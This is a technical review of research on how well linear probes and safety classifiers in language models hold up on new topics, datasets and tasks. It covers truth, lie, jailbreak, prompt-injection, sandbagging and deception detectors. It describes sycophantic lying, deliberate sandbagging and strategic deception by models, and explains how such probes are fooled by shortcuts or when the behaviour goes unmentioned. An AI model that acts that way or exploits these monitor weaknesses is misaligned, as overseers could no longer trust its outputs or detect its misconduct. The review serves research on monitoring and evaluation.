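Even when the wording varies freely, the topics in the training data can mislead a probe. If most texts on a topic have the same label, the probe can predict the label by recognizing the topic. A feature can also correlate with one label on one topic and the opposite label on another. For example, saying that something kills people usually counts against nuclear energy but in favour of gun control. A probe trained on arguments about nuclear energy could learn that mentions of death mean "against" and misclassify many arguments about gun control. A random split hides both problems because every topic appears in both the training and test sets.

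### One dataset, two splits

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, tested the same probes under both kinds of split. Their main dataset has 25,492 arguments on eight topics, each labeled by stance (for, against or neutral). They created three linguistic tasks from the same texts: predicting a word's part of speech, the dependency label that links two words, and the type of a named entity, such as a person or an organization. They labeled the data for these three tasks with the software library spaCy, so a perfect probe would also reproduce spaCy's mistakes. They trained linear probes on representations from seven small language models and from GloVe, a set of static embeddings.

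For the cross-topic test, Waldis and colleagues divided the topics into three groups and held out each group in turn. For the in-topic test, they drew three test sets at random. They gave both tests the same number of training and test rows, so a lack of training data can't explain the lower cross-topic scores. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

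| Task | Random split | New topics | Loss | Loss on a second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 65.9 | 65.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Dependency label | 29.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Named entity | 46.3 | 41.8 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Stance | 52.9 | 41.9 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The second dataset has 51,284 tweets on five financial topics. In both datasets, scores on the grammatical tasks fell little on new topics, while stance scores fell by far the most. With three labels, random guessing gives a macro F1 of at most 33, so the average stance probe's advantage over guessing shrank by more than half.

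The choice of split also changed which models seemed best at stance. BART was first under the random split, with 60.8, but third on new topics, with 44.4. ELECTRA rose from seventh to fourth because it lost only 3.5 points. The differences between larger models and small ones changed even more:

| Model | Parameters | Stance, random split | Stance, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 12 million | 54.8 | 45.9 |
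| BART | 121 million | 60.8 | 44.4 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 65.2 | 41.6 |
| Pythia, trained on deduplicated text | 12 billion | 66.1 | 50.4 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 66.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 13 billion | 67.2 | 43.2 |

Llama 2 beat ALBERT, a model about a thousand times smaller, by 12 points under the random split but trailed it by 1.7 points on new topics. Only the Pythia model trained on text without duplicates kept a clear lead. Waldis and colleagues plausibly credit the removal of duplicates, but they had only one pair of models to compare. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

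The limits of a linear probe explain at most part of the gap. Waldis and colleagues also trained five of the small models in full on the stance task. The average score rose to 66.3 under the random split and 56.3 on new topics, a gap of 10 points, compared with 13 points for probes on the same five models.

### New words and new topics

New topics bring new vocabulary, so part of the loss could come from the probe having memorized words in training. Waldis and colleagues scored five models separately on test items that had appeared in training and on those that had not. For named entities, the share of new items rose from 35% under the random split to 49% under the topic split. But average F1 also fell by about 3.5 points on seen entities and about 3.9 points on new ones. New entities scored about 7 points below seen ones, so increasing their share by 14 percentage points should lower the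 overall score by only about one point. This calculation is rough because macro F1 isn't a simple average over items, but it suggests that most of the 4.5-point loss has another cause.

The pattern is reversed for part of speech, where probes scored about 14 to 16 points lower on new words than they did overall. The share of new words rose only from 14% to 19% under the topic split, because most words in an argument are common to every topic. A topic split is therefore a poor test of whether a probe has memorized words.

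Waldis and colleagues also tried to remove topic vocabulary from the activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a token was low, medium or high in topic-specificity, projected out the directions it used, and trained new probes on what was left. ALBERT, BART and BERT lost little, and BART's dependency score rose by 3.2 points. GloVe lost 34.6 points on part of speech. Waldis and colleagues interpret such losses as reliance on topic-specific words, but the procedure probably removed part-of-speech information too. The medium class contained many function words, such as "on", "as" and "some", while the high class contained words such as "marijuana" and "uranium". A direction that separates these classes also helps to separate prepositions from nouns, so removing it would lower a part-of-speech probe's score even if topic played no role.

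### Essay topics and language levels

In language exams, beginners and advanced students often write about different topics, so a probe can estimate a student's level from the topic. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested this possibility in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, using 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages. They trained five kinds of probe on seven embedding models to predict the writer's level on the European scale from A1 to C2, with the top two levels merged.

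They measured agreement with the human ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It penalizes large errors more than small ones. The probes averaged 0.587 with a random split and 0.379 when the test corpus was absent from training. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored about 0.45 and 0.34. The probes' advantage over this baseline therefore shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

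The corpora also differ in their mix of levels. Of the 806 Italian texts, only two are above B1. In one English corpus, where everyone answered the same prompt, 487 of the 488 texts are at B1 or higher. A probe could predict the level fairly well just by identifying the corpus, and this would raise its score on a random split.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties of the corpora instead of a general representation of proficiency. That seems right, but their test doesn't show how much of the drop in performance comes from the change of topic. Leaving out a corpus usually changes the topic, task and rating method together, and often the language. Kappa also tends to be lower in a corpus with a narrow range of levels, even if the probe's errors are no larger. They mention a study by Chi and colleagues that held out only the essay prompt, with similar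 groups of American students throughout, and reached a kappa of about 0.67. This suggests that a new topic alone may reduce performance much less, although Chi and colleagues predicted essay scores, not language levels.

### Truth probes on held-out subjects

Early research on truth probes already used topic splits. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published the probe that Levinstein and Herrmann later rebuilt. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a neural network with three hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements about five topics, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this for activations from five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. Accuracy was between 60% and 80%, depending on the topic. Asking the model directly, with a few examples in the prompt, gave at most 56%.

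Azaria and Mitchell held out topics so that the probe would have to extract what the model itself believed. The split ruled out memorized facts about a topic, but not other features that correlate with truth on every topic, as Levinstein and Herrmann's results with negation later showed.

Marks and Tegmark tested transfer between subjects that have even less in common. They trained probes on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), using both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, accuracy was above 95% with every kind of probe they tried. Transfer was generally better in the larger models and improved when the training data included statements and their opposites.

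The Spanish words are a lenient test, though, because the truth of a statement in that dataset has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish words too, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones, such as negated translations. High accuracy on the Spanish words alone therefore doesn't show whether a probe detects truth or plausible text. Marks and Tegmark base their case for truth on their results across all the datasets.

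### Truth directions for different tasks

The topics in these datasets differ, but the task is always to classify a short statement. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of tasks. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Most of their reported results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

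Probes transferred well between three datasets of general factual questions, but probes trained on other tasks mostly did poorly on the biology and mathematics datasets. Probes trained on the same task they were tested on did much better, so probes could read correctness from the activations. The transferred probes did worse because they used a direction that suited a different task.

Azizian and colleagues then compared the directions themselves. The cosine similarity of two weight vectors is

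cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, and the pair of question datasets with the best transfer was above 0.7. Across all pairs, similarity and transfer had a correlation of 0.59. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower similarities between three tasks in five models, with most under 0.17 and none above 0.31.

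"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these results. In Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 are much more closely aligned than random directions.

Cosines can also be low when two probes give nearly the same scores. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out that activations vary along only a small number of directions, fewer than 100 in their 8,192-dimensional data. A probe's weights in the remaining directions barely affect its scores, but they do affect the cosine. Suppose two probes agree perfectly in the directions along which activations vary, and these account for a tenth of each weight vector's squared length. If the rest is unrelated noise, the cosine is about 0.1.

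Ying and colleagues therefore used a version that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the test data, it is

(w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ × w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)

This Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC when probes trained on one dataset were tested on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity.

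The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and ranks its rows almost perfectly, so if the other probe's scores correlate with its scores, that probe must rank the rows well too. The measure describes transfer well and shows why ordinary cosines can mislead. But researchers can't use it to predict poor transfer to a new domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled data from that domain.

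### Lies that truth probes miss

Ying and colleagues also found that probes transfer to new topics in some cases but not others. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type, and probes trained on one type worked well on the others.

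They then tested the probes on two kinds of lying, and the AUROC was only about 0.55 on both. To test sycophantic lying, they first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. They then asked the same questions again, with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave up its own answer to agree with the expert. In the control rows, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given.

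For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies. This changes the definition of lying as well as the setting. A score of 0.55 fits neither a probe that detects literal falsehood, which should score close to 0 here, nor one that detects a breach of the user's expectations, which should score close to 1.

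A change in what counts as a lie doesn't explain the failure on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the questions the model had originally answered correctly. For those questions, the lies are false answers and the honest replies are true ones, as in the training data. But the format, with its biographies and lettered options, was also new, so the subject matter may not be the main cause.

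The distance between two domains also depends on how developers trained the model. In the base version of Llama 70B, before the training that turns it into a chat assistant, probes trained on four of the five types (all except ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying, which would already make a weak detector. In the chat version, the AUROC was 0.62. For the 8B model, it fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.59 in the chat version.

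### How a general direction can fail to transfer

A probe can fail on a new topic even if the model has a general representation of the property. For example, a probe trained on one topic may rely on the XOR of the property and the topic, which predicts the property within that topic but has the opposite relationship to it in the new one.

Let a be the property, such as truth, and b the topic, each equal to +1 or −1. Their product ab is −1 when exactly one of them is +1, so it carries the same information as their XOR. Suppose the activations contain both a and ab, along directions u and v of length 1 that are at right angles:

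h = α·a·u + β·ab·v + everything else

The strength of the general feature is α, and β is the strength of the feature that depends on the topic. Within the topic b = +1, ab equals a, so the two features are indistinguishable and a difference-of-means probe uses both. Its weights are proportional to αu + βv, which gives these scores:

- on the training topic: a × (α² + β²)
- on the other topic: a × (α² − β²)

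The algebra is the same as for negation, with topic in place of polarity, so the scores reverse on the new topic if β is larger than α. The activations still contain the general feature, and training on equal numbers of rows from both topics would isolate it.

If every direction also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the accuracies are:

| α | β | Trained on one topic, tested on it | Trained on one topic, tested on the other | Trained on both topics |
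|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99% | 91% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% | 50% | 93% |
| 1 | 2 | 99% | 9% | 84% |

A researcher who saw only the first column of accuracies would have no way to tell the three cases apart.

The argument matters only if models do represent such combinations. In the XOR experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of them negated. A linear probe could pick out, with almost perfect accuracy, the statements that had either "Alice:" or "not" but not both. The model has no obvious use for this combination. After Marks shuffled the network's weights, the probe did no better than 75%, which a linear probe can reach by getting three of the four equally common cases right.

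Probes often still work after the data changes, so not all such combinations can be as strong as the features they combine. In the same experiments, a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements. Marks also found that the combination of "Alice:" and "not" accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than either feature alone. So β is probably smaller than α in many cases, but no general rule fixes their ratio. Number comparisons are an exception in LLaMA-2-13B, where Marks and Tegmark found that true and false "larger than" statements separate in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements, as they would if β were greater than α. In the 70B model, both separate in the same direction.

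### Can joint training find a general direction?

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains together, including both kinds of lying, and it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They too conclude that general truth directions exist, and they attribute their own failures to training on one domain, which does not find those directions.

This is true by their definition, which only requires a direction to classify the data correctly. But it doesn't show that the direction would work on a domain missing from training, because a joint probe has thousands of weights and can add up several separate directions, one for each domain.

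A small extension of the XOR model shows how easily this happens. Give each domain i its own direction vᵢ, at right angles to u and to the others, so that activations in domain i contain a × (αu + βvᵢ). A difference-of-means probe trained on k domains has weights proportional to αu + (β/k)(v₁ + … + vₖ). With the same noise as before and β = 4, its AUROC is:

| Domains in training | No general feature (α = 0): seen domain | No general feature: new domain | Weak general feature (α = 1): seen domain | Weak general feature: new domain |
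|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 41 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

With seven training domains, the scores on seen domains are 0.98 without a general feature and 0.99 with one, so a clear difference appears only on the new domain.

Azizian and colleagues found this pattern in real data. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse on each task than a probe trained for it alone. Adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. But when they trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, scores dropped substantially whichever task they left out, so they could infer little about a new task from scores on the training tasks. They also used the seventh task's labels to fit a combination of the other six directions, but this still did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh task.

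After removing the joint direction from the activations, Ying and colleagues could train another joint probe that also worked across domains, and they repeated this to get five such directions. They then removed all five, along with directions that only some domains shared, and still found directions that worked in one domain but were close to chance in the others. This is good evidence that narrow truth directions exist, but weaker evidence for general ones, because each of the five could again be a sum of narrow directions. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why adding a joint direction to the 8B model's computation slightly hurt its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while adding most of the narrow directions slightly helped.

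Liu, Chen and colleagues ran the largest test on unseen tasks in an older paper, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). They trained linear probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, was right on 82% of new TruthfulQA rows but only 54% of rows from the eight test datasets. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the probes trained on all 41 datasets reached 69% with logistic regression and 70% with the difference of means. On Mistral 7B, the difference of means reached 77%.

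These results suggest that something carries over to new tasks, and that α isn't zero. Adding more tasks to the training data generally improved the scores, and using 10 rows from each dataset worked about as well as using 800. Both results fit the simple model, in which a probe improves on new domains by seeing more domains. But 70% is only about 5 points better than asking the model whether each answer was correct. When the training data included rows from the test datasets, logistic regression rose to 79%. Adding the test dataset itself helped even when the training data already covered other datasets of the same kind, but more than half of that gain came from the two summary datasets. The probe may have learned how false summaries in those datasets differ from true ones.

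The test tasks were also not completely new. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write false answers for many of the datasets that lacked them, including TriviaQA, one of the test datasets. If these answers have a recognizable style, a probe could learn it from the training tasks and use it on a new one. Azizian and colleagues avoided this problem by using the model's own correct and incorrect answers, which may be one reason their joint probes transferred less well. They also trained on far fewer tasks.

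A more direct test would train a joint probe on every domain except sycophantic lying, and then test it on sycophantic lying. The training data would include expectation-inverted lying and the other deception benchmarks. Ying and colleagues' data would allow this test, but they don't report it. They recommend training lie detectors on data that are as diverse as possible, and warn that new kinds of deception may still evade the detectors.

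## How far do random splits overstate safety classifiers?

Training a probe to flag harmful requests takes many harmful and harmless prompts, which researchers usually get by pooling existing datasets. One dataset may be a list of harmful requests and another a collection of office emails. Many of these datasets contain only one class, so a probe can predict the label by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. A random split puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets, so a probe that relies on this shortcut still scores well on the test set.

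### How much the source gives away

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this problem with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions planted in material, such as an email, that an AI system reads for its user) and attempts to extract a secret password. For most tests, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five only benign ones, and six both.

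A classifier that identified every prompt's source but could not recognize attacks would be right about 90% of the time if it gave each prompt the more common label in its source. Its AUROC would be about 0.974 if it ranked prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their source. Both figures follow from the dataset sizes.

A prompt's source dataset is easy to identify. A linear classifier trained on final-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B named the correct dataset for 89.1% of prompts, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active.

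Probes trained to detect harm pick up these differences too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two safety probes on a pair of harmless text collections, which a probe that detects only harm should not be able to tell apart. The early-layer probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.866, but scored only 0.643 on harmful and harmless prompts from a single benchmark. The middle-layer probe detected harm much better (0.933), but also separated the harmless collections (0.792). At a threshold where the middle-layer probe blocked 1.8% of the harmless calibration texts, it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

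### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin trained logistic regression probes on the activation at the last token of the user's message, then compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

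Fomin reports losses of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the loss calculated from the smallest model's rounded scores is nearly 17. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in which the benign prompt outranked the malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Six of the datasets come with an official test set. These gave an AUROC of 0.997, no lower than cross-validation, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data. The accuracy of the Llama probes on each dataset shows what the official test sets miss:

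| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Official test set | Whole dataset held out | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Mosscap is a clear case of a source that reveals the label. Every prompt in it is an attempt to extract a password, and Fomin put the same system message before each one, so a probe could learn to associate that message with the "malicious" label. But accuracy fell most on the jayavibhav dataset, where half the prompts are benign and recognizing the source doesn't help predict the label. There, the probe may have learned how this dataset's malicious prompts differ in style from its benign ones. The datasets may also differ in what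 they label malicious, in which case part of the drop comes from a change in the task rather than leakage. The two accuracy columns also use different samples, and deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts.

Across five of the six mixed datasets, the weighted average loss was 12.5 points, so single-class sources can't be the only cause. Fomin left out the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious.

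Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can also be too lenient when a similar dataset stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and their activations are similar. When Fomin held out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them between purely benign datasets. Holding out one of those datasets therefore leaves copies of some of its prompts in the training data.

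Even with these losses, the held-out probes caught more indirect prompt injections and jailbreaks than Llama Guard, a separate model that Meta trained to screen conversations. Llama Guard flagged 3.0% of benign prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, the probes caught 60% of indirect prompt injections, compared with 27% for Llama Guard, and 56% of jailbreaks, compared with 29%. Llama Guard was far better on direct harmful requests, catching 97% to the probes' 64%.

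### One AUROC from 17 probes

A held-out dataset with only one class has no AUROC, because AUROC compares pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt. Fomin therefore pooled the scores of all 17 probes, one for each held-out dataset, and calculated a single AUROC. Based on the dataset sizes, about 2% of the pairs in that calculation come from the same dataset. In the other 98%, different probes scored the two prompts.

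Pooling scores from different probes can make the AUROC too low. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.3 and a benign one 0.1, while another gives 0.9 and 0.5. Each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the first probe's malicious prompt (0.3) scores below the second probe's benign one (0.5).

Pooling held-out datasets can also make the AUROC too high. Suppose there are two datasets of 100 prompts each, one with 90 malicious prompts and the other with 10. The probes can't detect attacks, but they score every prompt in the first dataset above every prompt in the second because the first resembles other malicious sources. The AUROC within each dataset is 0.5. The pooled data has 10,000 pairs of a malicious and a benign prompt. In 8,200 of these pairs, the prompts come from different datasets, and the malicious one scores higher in 8,100. In the other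 1,800, both prompts come from the same dataset and the malicious one scores higher half the time by chance, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

Fomin's results show signs of both problems. The best threshold for a dataset varied from 0.01 to 0.73, so a score of 0.3 from one probe didn't mean the same as 0.3 from another. A small neural network was only 1.7 points less accurate than the linear probe on average, but its pooled AUROC was 7 points lower (0.841), which could happen if its scores were less comparable across datasets. Within the mixed datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, which the pooled figure doesn't show.

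Holding out a large malicious dataset also changes the class balance. Without BIPIA, the malicious share of the training data falls from 47% to 39%. This could lower the scores of the held-out prompts, as Austin and colleagues described for single rows. Fomin weighted the classes equally in training, which should remove most of this effect.

The accuracy losses within single datasets are easier to interpret than the 8.4-point loss in pooled AUROC, but they depend on the threshold, which Fomin set at 0.5. A better threshold would have raised the F1 score by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset. It would have raised the score by less than one point on jayavibhav, so a poor threshold doesn't explain the 25-point loss there.

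### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which features caused the problem, Fomin measured how much each one's weight in the probe changed when a dataset was missing. If w is a feature's weight in the probe trained on all datasets and w₋ᵢ its weight without dataset i, its retention is

r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means no single dataset matters much to the feature's weight. A value near 0 means the weight almost disappears when one of the datasets is removed, and a negative value means it changes sign. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

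Some of these features may not be shortcuts. Six of the Llama features depended on Mosscap, which supplied nearly all the password-extraction attempts. A feature that detected such attempts would lose its weight without Mosscap even if it were a real sign of an attack. Removing all 14 features hardly changed the held-out AUROC, because others took their place. Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

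Seven attempts to make the probes generalize better also had little effect:

| Remedy | Change in overall leave-one-dataset-out result (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalize representations from which a second classifier can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
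| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

Removing the dataset directions had large effects that mostly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of emails with injected instructions, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the instructions appear in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Fomin concluded that the activations represent dataset identity and safety along partly overlapping directions.

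Much of that overlap may come from the benchmark itself. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so removing the directions that identify a dataset also removes information about harm. Sahoo and colleagues' regression on the source benchmark removed the differences between their classes in much the same way.

### Probes trained on one pair of datasets

Some probes are trained on much less varied data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time, using the last token's activation in the final layer. They held out a random 20% of the prompts for testing, and accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and dataset.

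Wang and colleagues then trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, together with one of two harmful datasets, and tested on three datasets that the classifiers had not seen. They report accuracy, which is hard to interpret because each test set has only one class. A classifier that called everything harmless would score 100% on Dolly, the harmless test set, and 0% on the other two. The share of prompts that each classifier flagged as harmful is more informative:

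| Model | Harmful training set | Flagged in HarmBench (harmful) | Flagged in AdvBench (harmful) | Flagged in Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |
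| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

The first Llama classifier flagged two to three times as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, so some of what it had learned applied to the new data, but its threshold was far too high for that data. The second Gemma classifier flagged more harmless prompts than harmful ones, and changing its threshold is unlikely to fix that.

More varied training data seems to help a lot. Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 90.8% of AdvBench without having been trained on it, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different classifiers, and Fomin's training data for the AdvBench test included HarmBench.

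### Wording and trigger words

Wang and colleagues also ran naive Bayes classifiers on the random-split tests. These classifiers count words or short sequences of words and ignore the activations, yet their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The probes' scores of 98% or more are therefore weak evidence that they detected harmfulness rather than wording, though this doesn't prove that they relied on the same words.

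In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues kept the form of harmful prompts but had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned prompts were harmless, but the classifiers flagged most of them as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned the phrasing of harmful benchmarks.

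The cleaned prompts probably exaggerate this failure. Wang and colleagues seem to have cleaned whole datasets, including the prompts they trained on. On MaliciousInstruct, for example, every score is a whole percentage, as it would be for all 100 prompts but not for a fifth of them. If so, most cleaned prompts had a near-copy in training with the opposite label, which lowers accuracy for the same reason as in Yen's matched pairs. Paraphrasing would remove the resemblance and raise the score. Cleaning only the held-out prompts would show how much of the failure remains.

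Another of their tests doesn't have this problem. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions with alarming vocabulary in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of error in probes that monitor text as it arrives. Those probes often flagged harmless biology prompts because of individual technical terms.

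The models could recognize harmful requests when asked. Without any training examples, three of them correctly labelled at least 96.5% of the prompts in two harmful and two harmless datasets. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they report this test only on the original prompts, so we don't know whether the models would have outperformed the probes on the cleaned ones.

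### Shortcuts that survive a dataset hold-out

Holding out a dataset removes only the shortcuts specific to that dataset. If harmful prompts in every dataset contain the same telltale words, a probe can learn them from the training datasets and use them on the held-out one. *The Illusion of Intent* reports this for probes that detect malicious intent in AI agents. The probes scored nearly perfectly across datasets, but removing highly predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

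The size of that fall raises a question about the study's explanation that the probes are sophisticated keyword counters. Without keywords, a pure keyword counter should score about 0.5, which is chance. A score below 0.10 means the probes ranked nearly every malicious prompt below the benign ones. Perhaps removing the keywords affected malicious prompts more than benign ones, or left behind a feature that lowers the scores of malicious prompts. In either case, the original score of 1.0 clearly depended on vocabulary, and the dataset hold-out had not revealed this.

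In a harder test, the same study gave standard probes benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and the probes did poorly. In a small pilot, training on pairs of such prompts made probes substantially more robust to them.

Shared structure can have the same effect as shared words. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied probes that detect prompt injections in an agent that operates a computer. They argue that a near-perfect score on clean and attacked inputs doesn't by itself show that a probe detects malicious content, because the inputs also differ in other ways. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) extends the work to six text-based agents and traces the probes' shortcut to the position, length and formatting of the text. If the injected text in every dataset is longer than the clean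 text or comes at a different point in the conversation, holding out datasets won't reveal that a probe relies on those differences.

### Evidence written in the text

Sometimes what the probe is supposed to find is written in the text. Researchers who study sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, often create examples by telling the model to underperform. A probe can then detect the instruction instead of the sandbagging, and no way of splitting the data prevents this, because every positive example contains the instruction.

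*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias depend on text that gives the behaviour away. When the researchers filtered out this text, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Such filtering is already standard practice in evaluating monitors that read only a model's output.

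The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. In these models, probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging result suggests that the probe had relied almost entirely on text that mentioned the behaviour. But this training may also change how a model represents the behaviour, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference.

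### Deception probes across datasets

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. These are already cross-dataset results rather than scores from a random split. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probe on simple facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or sandbagging.

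An independent test posted on a forum in 2026 found much worse transfer in five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three of the same datasets, on roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging, and trained a separate probe on each. On held-out dialogues from the training dataset, the average AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across the models. When the probes were tested on the other two datasets, the average across all 30 tests was 0.468.

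Five tests lower that average. In them, probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging usually ranked honest answers above deceptive ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests average about 0.52, which is close to chance.

The test doesn't contradict the results on the 70B model. Its probes were trained on the deception datasets rather than on instructed facts. The 70B model also wrote all the responses, so the smaller models were processing another model's lies. A change of format may explain the reversal, since the sandbagging data consist of multiple-choice answers and the roleplaying data are free dialogue.

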